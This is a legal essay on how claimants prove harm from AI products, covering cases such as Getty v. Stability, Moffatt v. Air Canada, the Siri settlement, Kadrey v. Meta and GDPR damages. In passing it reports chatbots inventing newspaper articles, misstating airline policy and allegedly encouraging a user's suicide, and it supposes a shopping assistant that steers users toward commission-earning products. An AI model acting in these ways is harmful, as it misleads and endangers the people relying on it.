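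Stability's experiments were no better as a measure of frequency. It took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions of its model, and got no watermarks. If the pictures were independent of one another, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. By one published estimate, Stability's own channels were producing two million pictures a day worldwide, so that rate could mean 1,500 watermarks a day. The experts agreed that Getty's tests probably overstated how common watermarks were and that Stability's probably understated it, so neither side had measured the true rate.

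Getty could have looked for its watermarks in the pictures that users made on DreamStudio, Stability's website for the model. Stability held more than 243 million of these pictures. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive, and Getty dropped its request for them. A sample would have been much cheaper. If one picture in a thousand carried a watermark, a random 10,000 should have contained about ten. The judge noted that Getty could have sampled the pictures and held that it could not complain about the consequences of choosing not to.

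### Findings by version

| Version and release | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|
| v1.x, August 2022 | A UK user saw one; no infringement found | A UK user saw one; infringement under 10(1) and 10(2) |
| v2.x, from November 2022 | A UK user saw one; infringement under 10(2) only | No evidence that a user saw one |
| SD XL, mid-2023 | No evidence that a user saw one | No evidence that a user saw one |
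| v1.6, November 2023 | No evidence that a user saw one | No evidence that a user saw one |

For v1.x, the findings cover only pictures that people made through Stability's own services. The judge held that Stability was not responsible for the copies of the model that university researchers had released on other sites.

Getty's experimenters tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from SD XL or v1.6 and failed. Separate tests for its copyright claim produced four watermarks, one from a prompt that named Getty Images and the rest from copied or reworded captions. Getty argued that a lack of complaints from real users proved little, because people throw spoilt pictures away. The judge agreed that they probably do, but she still thought the lack of complaints about the later versions was striking, since Reddit users had complained about the earlier ones. Getty had also searched Reddit, Twitter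 and Discord, and it has 700,000 customers who might have reported watermarks to it.

Under this part of the ruling, a judge can decide from her own impression whether a picture would confuse people, so a claim rarely fails for lack of evidence of confusion. But Getty had to prove on the balance of probabilities that a model had shown a watermark to somebody in Britain, because that is a question about a past event.

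### The pictures that counted

Most trade mark cases involve one logo that always looks the same. Stable Diffusion generates a new version of the watermark each time, sometimes clear and sometimes smeared, so proof that one picture infringes does not show that the next one does. The court had therefore ordered the parties to compare the marks with four example pictures.

The clearest Getty Images watermark was on a picture of Obama, and it differed from the real one by little more than an apostrophe. But Getty's experiments had produced it from a copied caption, so the judge refused to treat it as typical of what users saw. The remaining evidence was a picture of a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom, which a real user had made with v2.1 and posted online in December 2022. Its watermark seemed to read "gettyimaiges". The judge thought an average consumer might notice the additional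 "i", so the sign was not identical to the mark and the section 10(1) claim over the Getty name failed. The sign was still very similar, and the finding that the Getty Images mark was infringed under section 10(2) rests entirely on this picture.

The iStock findings rest on two other examples. One showed spaceships and came from a "vector art" prompt in Getty's experiments with v1.2. A real user made the other with an unknown version. Both watermarks were identical to the registered name, which was enough for section 10(1). The judge also found a likelihood of confusion under section 10(2).

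Almost no evidence of actual confusion supported that second finding. In October 2022 an American user had asked Getty whether he could legally use pictures with iStock watermarks in his projects, and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Smith took this as support for her view that many users would suspect a licensing deal. She also rejected Stability's argument that users alone controlled the model's output, because Stability was responsible for the training data that the watermarks came from.

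After the judge circulated her draft judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more "news photo" pictures from its experiments. She refused because Getty had made no submissions about them at trial. The lack of results for Getty's name on v1.x is therefore partly due to how Getty argued its case.

### No proof of injury to the brand

Getty lost on all three kinds of injury under section 10(3), even though Stability admitted that the marks were well known and did not dispute that the watermarks would call them to mind.

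On dilution, Getty had pleaded that people would use Stable Diffusion to make pictures like Getty's without paying. But the claim concerned only pictures with a watermark, so anyone using Stable Diffusion to avoid a watermarked Getty picture would just get another watermarked picture, usually of worse quality. More evidence would not have fixed this flaw. At trial, Getty argued instead that a "proliferation" of watermarked pictures would make its name less distinctive. This argument was more sensible, but it depended on the number of pictures, which Getty had not tried to estimate. The judge also had no evidence of any real user seeing one after early 2023.

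The best evidence of tarnishment was 19 pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus that carried Getty watermarks and showed her partly undressed. They were among at least 1,000 pictures of her that Getty's experimenters had generated. The judge accepted that a real user could have got something similar by accident, and that proof of this would be good evidence of tarnishment, but she had no example from outside the lawsuit. She reasoned that people might delete a watermarked landscape without complaining, but that somebody would have complained if innocent requests for a pop star were producing pornography with Getty's name on it.

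Getty also feared that people would blame it for badly distorted pictures. The judge thought this could support a claim if the picture and its watermark looked convincing enough, but she did not know how often that happened. The claim of unfair advantage failed because it is hard to see what Stability gained. A watermark makes a picture useless to the person who wanted it, and Stability had been trying to remove the watermarks.

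A few pictures were enough to prove infringement because sections 10(1) and 10(2) concern what a sign looks like and how people would understand it. Harm to a reputation, however, depends on how many people saw the pictures and what they did afterwards. Getty might have had a stronger case if it had used Stability's stored images to estimate how often fake watermarks appeared, and surveyed picture buyers to compare those who had seen them with those who had not. But the survey might have found no difference, since people who see a garbled watermark may blame Stability rather than Getty.

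The lack of numbers also led the judge to refuse additional damages, which punish especially blatant infringement, because she could not find that the infringement was widespread. She left other consequences of her ruling to a later hearing. Ordinary compensation would also be hard to prove, since nobody knows how many infringing pictures reached British users.

### Claims that Getty lost for other reasons

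Getty abandoned most of its copyright case shortly before closing arguments. It had claimed that Stability infringed copyright by training the model, but it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK. The training had taken place abroad, where UK copyright does not apply, so searching for more evidence would not have helped.

Getty dropped its claim over pictures that allegedly copied its photographs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. Getty also dropped its claim for infringement of its database rights, which depended on this claim and another it had dropped.

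The only remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. Smith dismissed it on the meaning of the statute, holding that a model that does not store any of the photographs is not a copy of them, regardless of how its developer trained it.

The judge did not decide Getty's claim for passing off, the English tort of misleading customers into thinking that one trader's goods are another's. Passing off requires a misrepresentation that damages the claimant's goodwill or probably will. Getty said simply that this claim would succeed or fail with its trade mark claims. The judge was not sure that it would, because users see a watermark only after they have chosen Stable Diffusion, and the tort may not cover confusion that arises so late. Neither side wanted to argue the point further, and she could not see what the claim would add to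 Getty's partial win.

Both companies called the judgment a victory. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) reports that Getty welcomed the finding that the model's provider, not the user, is responsible for the marks, and that it plans to use the English findings of fact in its American lawsuit. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" point but refused Stability permission on trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). She also refused to attach a penal notice, which warns that disobeying a court order can lead to prison or a fine (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). The Court of Appeal hearing concerned copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' preview, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, so the trade mark findings seem likely to stand whatever the court decides.

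### The easier American standard

American law once set a similar obstacle. In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the lingerie chain Victoria's Secret sued a small Kentucky shop called Victor's Little Secret. The US Supreme Court held that the owner of a famous mark had to prove actual dilution, though not necessarily lost sales. Congress changed the rule in 2006. The owner now has to show only that the defendant's use is likely to cause dilution, and the statute says that this applies regardless of actual or likely confusion, competition or actual economic injury. (This dilution concerns a brand's distinctiveness, unlike the "market dilution" argued over in copyright cases.)

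Since the end of 2020, courts have also presumed irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair, once a trade mark owner proves infringement or likely dilution. A claimant normally has to prove irreparable harm to get an injunction, but in these cases the defendant has to disprove it. The presumption does not set the amount of compensation, and an owner can recover money for dilution only if the defendant acted wilfully.

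Under American dilution law, Getty would not have needed evidence of changed economic behaviour, but it would still have needed to show that Stability's use was likely to weaken or tarnish its name. An American judge might also have hesitated over pictures that existed only because of the lawsuit. The law also protects only marks that the general consuming public across the country widely recognises, so a name known mainly to picture editors might not qualify, although it could have a "reputation" under English law.

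### Newspapers and articles they never wrote

Publishers have used these rules against AI developers whose chatbots put the publishers' names on invented articles. In February 2025 Advance Local Media and more than a dozen other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in New York. Most of their case concerns copyright, but they also allege trade mark infringement and false designation of origin, which means misleading people about where something comes from. In one example, they asked Cohere's model for a Guardian article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. It produced a piece under the Guardian's name that confused the attack with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

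In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the trade mark claims against Cohere, holding that the publishers had plausibly alleged confusion. She was assessing their complaint, not their evidence, and there appears to have been no later ruling on whether real readers were misled.

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, mostly over copyright, and included a dilution claim. It alleged that one of OpenAI's models had invented a Times article linking orange juice to a type of cancer. The Times argues that readers will trust it less if its name appears on false or poor-quality work. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed similar dilution claims by the Daily News and other newspapers to continue against the same two companies. No court appears to have decided yet whether the chatbots' answers were likely to dilute any of the newspapers' marks.

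The publishers may face the objection Getty faced. OpenAI has accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products to produce the examples in the complaint. But the newspapers asked for the kind of data Getty passed up. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The newspapers wanted them mainly for their copyright claims, but a sample of that size could also show how often ChatGPT credits a newspaper with something it never published.

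## When can consumers prove that an AI product cost them something?

A consumer who spent money because of a chatbot's bad advice may have a receipt showing the amount, while a newspaper can't easily calculate how much an AI-invented article damaged its reputation.

### Two fares and a screenshot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer contained a link to the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before flying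 home. Air Canada still would not pay after months of emails, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

The claim went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes informally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers, using only documents, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means the airline carelessly gave false information to a customer who lost money by reasonably relying on it. Unlike most negligence claims, a claim for negligent misrepresentation covers purely financial loss. Rivers thought the relationship between an airline and its customer was enough to create a duty of care.

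Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that it contained "misleading words". The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of that website against another.

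Reliance was almost as easy to show. Moffatt said they would not have taken a last-minute trip at full price, and Rivers found that Moffatt's conduct fitted this account, because Moffatt asked about discounts before booking and applied for one soon after.

That left the amount. Moffatt said that an Air Canada agent had quoted about C$380 each way by telephone. The airline knew what its own bereavement fare was but offered no evidence of it, so Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped it, and accepted Moffatt's figure. He added taxes and charges and awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and the tribunal's fee. (The amounts he lists for each flight actually give a difference of C$670.88. Two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

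Air Canada defended the case badly. For instance, it relied on contract terms without producing them, and a better-prepared company might have had a contractual defence. Even so, the loss would have been easy to calculate, because the same seat had two prices and the wrong answer led Moffatt to pay the higher one. The small sum might have been a bigger obstacle in an ordinary court, where a lawyer would have cost more than the claim was worth.

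### The price premium

Someone who buys a phone for a feature that doesn't exist yet knows what she paid, but not what the phone would have sold for without the promise of that feature. Under the price premium theory, false advertising raises what people will pay for a product, so buyers lose the difference even if nothing else goes wrong. If a phone sells for $1,000 with a promised assistant and would have sold for $950 without the promise, each buyer has overpaid by $50, whether or not she would ever have used the assistant.

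The theory suits American class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the US Supreme Court required claimants seeking damages for a whole class to measure the loss in a way that matches the wrong they allege. A single overcharge percentage can meet this requirement for millions of buyers.

Apple's advertising for its voice assistant, Siri, led to the largest test so far of the theory on an AI feature. Apple showed off a more capable Siri in June 2024. It promoted the new Siri again when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September (Fortune, 2026). In March 2025 Apple told customers the new features would come later. Buyers sued under the consumer laws of nearly every state.

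Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs' experts valued the missing features. Steven Gaskin, a survey expert, used conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in features and price. If many people pick a $1,050 phone with a feature over a $1,000 phone without it, the feature is worth at least $50 to them. Gaskin estimated the premium for an "AI Enhanced Siri" over basic Siri at 5.5% of the price. Colin Weir, an economist, applied this to about 37 million phones sold at an average of roughly $1,110, which came to $61.06 a phone and $2.26 billion in total.

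Apple replied that it had always told customers the features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than twenty others, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri. The biggest threat to the buyers' claim was Apple's argument that the damages would disappear once it delivered the features. In a 2013 case against Hewlett-Packard, a judge had refused to certify a class partly because a software update had given the buyers what they paid for. Apple's argument seems too strong, because a late feature is worth less than one delivered on time. If a buyer keeps her phone for three years and the new Siri arrives halfway through, she has arguably lost about half the premium, or $30.

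The survey estimates how much buyers value a feature, but their loss depends on what Apple would have charged without the promise. The basic iPhone 16 started at $799, the same as the iPhone 15 a year earlier. The claimants can answer that Apple would have had to charge less for an iPhone 16 without the promise of a new Siri. That may be true, but Apple never sold the phone on those terms, so there is no actual price to compare.

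Apple agreed to pay $250 million, about 11% of Weir's maximum. Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally approved the deal in July 2026 (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026) and will hold the final hearing on 29 September 2027. Payments start at $25 a phone but can fall, or rise to $95, depending on how many people claim. If the court grants all the fees and costs the lawyers expect to request, about $174 million will be left. That is enough to pay $25 each on about seven million phones, a little under a fifth of those sold.

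To collect, buyers must say that they expected the new Siri features and did not receive them, but they need not show that they would have paid less. Some claimants objected that class members' claims differed greatly in value and asked for subclasses, but the judge thought the features were worth the same on every eligible phone. The judge made no finding on liability, and Apple's lawyers will not cross-examine Gaskin about the 5.5% before a jury. The settlement shows that a price premium claim can make a company pay a substantial sum, but not that the claimants could have proved the claim at trial.

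Tesla's customers can show more clearly what they paid for the promise of self-driving, because Tesla sold its "Full Self-Driving" software as a separate option, at one time for $15,000. In August 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let groups of Californian buyers sue as a class over Tesla's claims that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves. Her ruling did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and it awarded no money. If the buyers prove that Tesla misled them, experts will probably argue about how much to deduct for what the software could do, such as changing lanes with the driver watching.

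### A false record that nobody has read

U.S. federal courts also require standing, meaning the person suing must have a concrete injury of their own. The leading case on false records is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

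Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of them to lenders or other businesses during the seven months the case covered. A jury awarded each class member about $7,300 in statutory and punitive damages, more than $60 million in all, although an appeals court later reduced the sum.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could recover for the inaccurate alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a company's breach of a statute does not by itself give anyone standing in federal court. The claimant must have suffered a harm closely related to one courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a lender that a customer may be a terrorist meets that test because it resembles defamation. Kavanaugh compared an alert that stays in the company's files to an insulting letter that its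 writer leaves in a desk drawer.

The other 6,332 people argued that TransUnion might have sent their alerts at any time. The majority replied that an imminent risk can justify an injunction, but that a claimant seeking damages must show that the risk came true or caused a separate harm, such as distress. There was no evidence that these people had known about the alerts while the risk lasted.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. He argued that courts had historically heard claims for the violation of a private right without requiring further harm, and that Congress had given each consumer a right to reasonable care over her file. He also thought the risk was serious enough in any case, since TransUnion had sent almost a quarter of the alerts within seven months. In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts should usually defer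 to Congress about which risks are real.

Suppose an AI tool that screens tenants stores a false summary saying that a landlord once evicted Ms Hale. Under the majority's rule, she cannot recover damages in federal court while the summary is unread, however careless the developer was. On Thomas's view, she could sue at once if a statute gave her a right to an accurate file. If a landlord reads the summary, she has standing under either view. If the landlord's software uses it to reject her automatically, the lost flat is a concrete injury even though no person saw the summary. If she had an application pending, she might also persuade a judge that the risk was imminent enough to order the file corrected.

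Kavanaugh's comparison to a letter in a drawer fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because the false statement may not exist anywhere until somebody asks a question. In that case, Ms Hale could not point even to an unsent statement.

A judge dismissed a privacy suit against Google on the same reasoning in July 2026. The claimants in *Thele v. Google* said that Google had switched on its AI model Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without their consent, and that Gemini "could have" picked up medical and financial details from their messages. Wen (2026), a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, explains that the judge found no concrete harm because the claimants had not identified any personal data that Gemini actually accessed or used. They could not get an injunction either, since they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. The judge allowed them to amend their complaint,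 according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). Amending it may not help much, because only Google will have the best evidence of what Gemini read until discovery.

### Lost money or property

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, but California has its own limit on consumer suits. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private individuals could once enforce it even if they had lost nothing. In 2004 voters changed the law so that a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement does not apply to public prosecutors.

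A small loss is enough. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but California's Supreme Court held that a buyer who would not have bought one without the label had lost money. The judges reasoned, much as the Siri claimants later did, that a buyer who pays more because of a false label has lost the extra money, whatever the product's quality.

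Suits over suicides fit this rule awkwardly. In March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, a Florida man named Gavalas. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, 2026) reports the allegation that Gemini told the son he could let go of his physical form and join it in the metaverse. On 15 May Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing output and that the father had alleged no basis for his UCL claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In June the claimants answered Google's free-speech defence by arguing that Gemini's output is not speech (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

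The UCL requires a loss of money or property, and a death doesn't count as either. The father needs something like a subscription fee that his son would not have paid had he known the risks. If the son used only a free version, the father would have to find another loss. Lawyers sometimes argue that users of free services give up their personal data in exchange, but courts have divided over whether that data counts as property.

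Even a claimant who meets the requirement gets little money, because the UCL generally limits private claimants to injunctions and restitution of what they paid. A bereaved family would probably use it for the injunction. A $20 subscription might let them ask a judge to order changes to the chatbot, while they seek compensation for the death through negligence or product liability claims.

This may explain why the claim keeps appearing. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the first batch of coordinated suits against OpenAI included it, and The Answer San Diego reports that the murder-suicide case in federal court does too. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, say that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) calls this an unconventional consumer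 claim. If a court accepted it, the parents would have shown an unlawful practice but would still need to show that the practice had cost money.

One of the claims that went forward in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was under Florida's consumer statute (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). That statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so that claim too was unlikely to win her compensation for her son's suicide.

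### Losses without a second price

A consumer can usually prove her loss if she has a price, a record of what the company or its chatbot told her, and good evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Moffatt had all three. The Siri buyers had receipts and recorded advertisements, but had to pay experts to estimate the price of a phone that Apple never sold. The claimants in *Thele* could not show a price or a record of what Gemini had read.

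As people let AI systems shop for them, the hardest thing to prove will probably be what an unbiased system would have recommended. Suppose an assistant favours products that earn its developer a commission, and Ms Hale pays $40 for a kettle when an unbiased answer would have led her to an equally good one for $30. She has the receipt and perhaps the conversation, but neither shows the unbiased answer, and asking the assistant again won't produce it. The developer could rerun her question with the commissions switched off, and may have made that comparison before launch. Her lawyers would need discovery to find out, even though she lost only $10.

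Some advice concerns choices that have no market price. If a chatbot wrongly tells a graduate that she can't get a visa, and she turns down a job abroad, she may have a record of the whole conversation and an offer letter stating the salary. To prove her loss, she would also have to show that she would have got the visa, how long she would have kept the job, and what she would have earned by staying in her own country.

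## Why do harms spread across society rarely lead to a successful claim?

Ms Hale paid $10 too much for her kettle. If ten million other shoppers did the same, together they lost $100 million, but hardly any of them would find it worth hiring a lawyer. This is a diffuse harm, one spread so widely that each person's share is small or cannot be separated out. The kettle is an easy example because each shopper lost a sum of money that a class action could collect. Many of the harms people expect AI to do to society are harder to divide into individual shares.

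### Falsehoods and public trust

Suppose chatbots tell millions of people that unnamed officials rigged an election, and trust in elections falls. Nobody can sue for defamation, because the falsehood does not identify anyone. If a voter sues over the damage to public life, an American federal court will dismiss her case for lack of standing, because she has only a generalised grievance that she shares equally with every other citizen. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court said that the interest everybody has in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. Claimants who sue a company also need an injury of their own, and most of the class in *TransUnion* lacked standing because they had not shown one.

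People can sue over a harm that many others share. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying organisation's finances, although every other voter lacked it too, because each plaintiff could have used it in deciding how to vote. A woman who misses an election because a chatbot gave her the wrong date therefore probably has standing, even if a million people made the same mistake. She would still struggle to put a price on her lost vote. Someone whose only complaint is that the country has become more suspicious cannot point to a specific event, like the missed election, that harmed them.

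She would also have to identify whose falsehoods caused the harm. Politicians, television and social media all affect public trust, and most people hear the same rumour from several of them. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how strict federal courts can be about tracing an injury to its source. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the claimants had not tied particular removals to particular officials.

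Such a claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to evidence. In 2020 a non-profit group in Washington State sued Fox News under the state's consumer law for allegedly telling viewers that the coronavirus was a hoax. The court dismissed the suit because the First Amendment protected the broadcasts, so nobody had to establish what viewers believed or did. Chatbot companies have also raised a First Amendment defence.

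### Income lost across a trade

Lost income is much easier to document than lost trust. If Ms Hale's design business loses half its clients to image generators, her accounts will show it. But she cannot recover in negligence, because she has suffered pure economic loss, which is a loss of money that does not result from injury to her body or property.

California's Supreme Court explained the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for about four months, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to protect their income. If the company had to compensate a restaurant, the restaurant's suppliers and their employees could claim next, and the judges saw no principled way to limit the claims.

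Courts make exceptions for some close relationships, such as Air Canada's with its passenger, but a developer has no such relationship with a designer who has never used its product. Competing for customers on price is also normally lawful. Ms Hale therefore needs to show that the developer took something of hers, which is why most suits by creative workers rely on copyright.

### Thirteen authors and a flood of books

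Meta downloaded books from pirate websites known as shadow libraries and used them to train its Llama language models. Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued. Meta relied on fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, and the most important is the effect on the market for the original work.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered three theories of market harm. The plaintiffs, who were authors, argued that Meta's Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert had got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria thought this argument circular, because anyone who copies without permission avoids a fee, so it would defeat fair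 use in every case.

Chhabria found the third theory, market dilution, far more promising. On this theory, a model trained on books lets people produce huge numbers of new books that copy none of the originals but compete with them for readers. He doubted that this would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but he thought it could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected copyright owners to win many future cases with this argument.

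The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Their evidence of it was a short passage in one expert's report, which cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria pointed out that they had not shown that Llama could write such books, that the books competed with theirs, or how many sales they would lose. They also had not compared this threat with the one they would face if developers could not train on copyrighted books.

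Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period soon after Llama 3's release. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it produced this evidence, the authors needed evidence of their own. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, but conceded that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". He wrote that the claim would have gone to trial if the authors had offered any evidence of dilution that a jury could have relied on.

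The hardest evidence to supply would be a comparison with what would have happened if the AI had not been trained on copied books. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 7,000 because of AI-written novels. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have cost her 2,500 sales anyway, the copying accounts for only 500 of the 3,000 lost sales. Since nobody built that model, an expert would have to estimate how well it would have written romance novels.

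Copyright law does help her in one respect. Judges weighing fair use consider what would happen if such copying became widespread, so she can rely on the combined effect of copying everybody's books. This helps because her own books are a tiny part of the training data, and Llama would be much the same without them.

The thirteen authors were also poorly placed to make the argument, since many readers choose a famous novelist by name. An obscure spy novelist probably has more to lose, but she is less likely to be able to pay for an economist, and if she has just started publishing, she has few past sales to compare with her current ones.

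### Dilution since *Kadrey*

Judges in the same court disagree about whether dilution counts. Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. *Training on Trial* (2026) contrasts the two rulings and notes that Alsup's separate finding about pirated copies led to one of the largest copyright settlements in American history. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Those authors could seek statutory damages for the pirated copies, which don't require proof of lost sales.

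The largest pending test of the dilution theory is the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms" of this kind, though he accepts that indirect substitution may count in appropriate circumstances. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, writes for Authors Alliance, which also opposes the theory and warns the court that a rule made for AI would spread beyond it and could apply to authors who build on earlier books. Another 55 outside parties have filed briefs, but the court has apparently not yet ruled on dilution.

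In March 2025, before *Kadrey*, Judge Eumi Lee refused a preliminary injunction to music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics. She found that their witnesses call the copying harmful in general terms but "fail to identify any specific harm", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. She was due to hear argument on fair use on 21 October 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, and does not appear to have ruled.

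A copyright owner has defeated a fair use defence on appeal, but in a simpler case. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) describes a September 2026 decision against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a legal search tool. Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so the publisher did not have to trace its losses through millions of new works by strangers. No court appears to have rejected a fair use defence because of dilution alone.

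### Small invasions of privacy

Privacy claims avoid some of these problems, because each person has a right over her own data and usually knows which company held it. They are still difficult because each claim is worth so little.

For several months in 2011 and 2012, Google allegedly tracked the browsing of about four million iPhone users in England and Wales without their consent. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on their behalf with money from a litigation funder. England has no general class action, so he used an old procedure that lets one person represent others with the "same interest". He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

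In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, "damage" meant financial loss or distress caused by the unlawful use of data, not the unlawful use itself. Lloyd also had to show what Google had done with each person's data. He had offered no individual evidence on either point because he based his case on claiming the same sum for everyone.

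The court would have let him represent the whole group to establish that Google had broken the law, after which each user could have claimed separately. But if proving one user's browsing history and distress costs £1,000, nobody will spend that to recover £750, and no funder will pay for a first stage that brings in no money. Panopticon's *Representation of the people* (2021), a post on a barristers' blog, points out that English courts can award damages for loss of control under a different tort, misuse of private information. A patient, Andrew Prismall, brought such a claim for about 1.6 million people whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The Court of Appeal rejected it in December 2024 because, to claim for everyone, he had to rely only on facts true of every patient, and some patients' records revealed almost nothing private.

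### What the EU counts as damage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expressly allows compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress. In the leading case, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from demographic data. The algorithm linked one man, known as UI, to a political party, and he found the association offensive. The company did not share the inference with anyone, but UI was upset and asked for €1,000.

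In *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person claiming compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation must prove a breach of the regulation, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. The damage does not have to be serious, because the regulation sets no minimum.

In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that losing control of one's data can be damage even if nobody misuses it. The claimant, an Austrian, had signed up for a German optician's newsletter, demanded to see his data thirteen days later, and claimed €1,000 when the optician refused. The court held that he must show he actually suffered such damage, and that any fear of future misuse must be well founded. He cannot recover anything if he handed over the data in order to manufacture a claim.

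*GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) reports a September 2025 ruling that GDPR damages serve only to compensate, so a company's degree of fault cannot increase them. English law has moved in a similar direction since *Lloyd*. In a claim over pension statements posted to old addresses, the Court of Appeal set no minimum level of harm but required the claimants' fears of misuse to be well founded (Freshfields, *Court of Appeal considers threshold for damage in data protection claims*, 2025).

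Awards are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested €100 each for people whose details leaked from Facebook. Allnutt and Becker (2024), in *Data breach actions*, put the number affected in Germany at six million, so Meta would owe €600 million if all of them collected it. The consumer federation vzbv has brought a collective action over the leak and says people need only show that it affected them.

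German courts have awarded more for Meta's tracking of people across other companies' websites. The Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt* (2026) announces awards of €1,500 each in four cases, and the Oberlandesgericht Naumburg's *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026) announces €1,200 and €1,250 in two others. An appeal court in Thuringia awarded €3,000, according to PPC Land's *Thuringia's court hits Meta with €3,000 damages for tracking without consent*.

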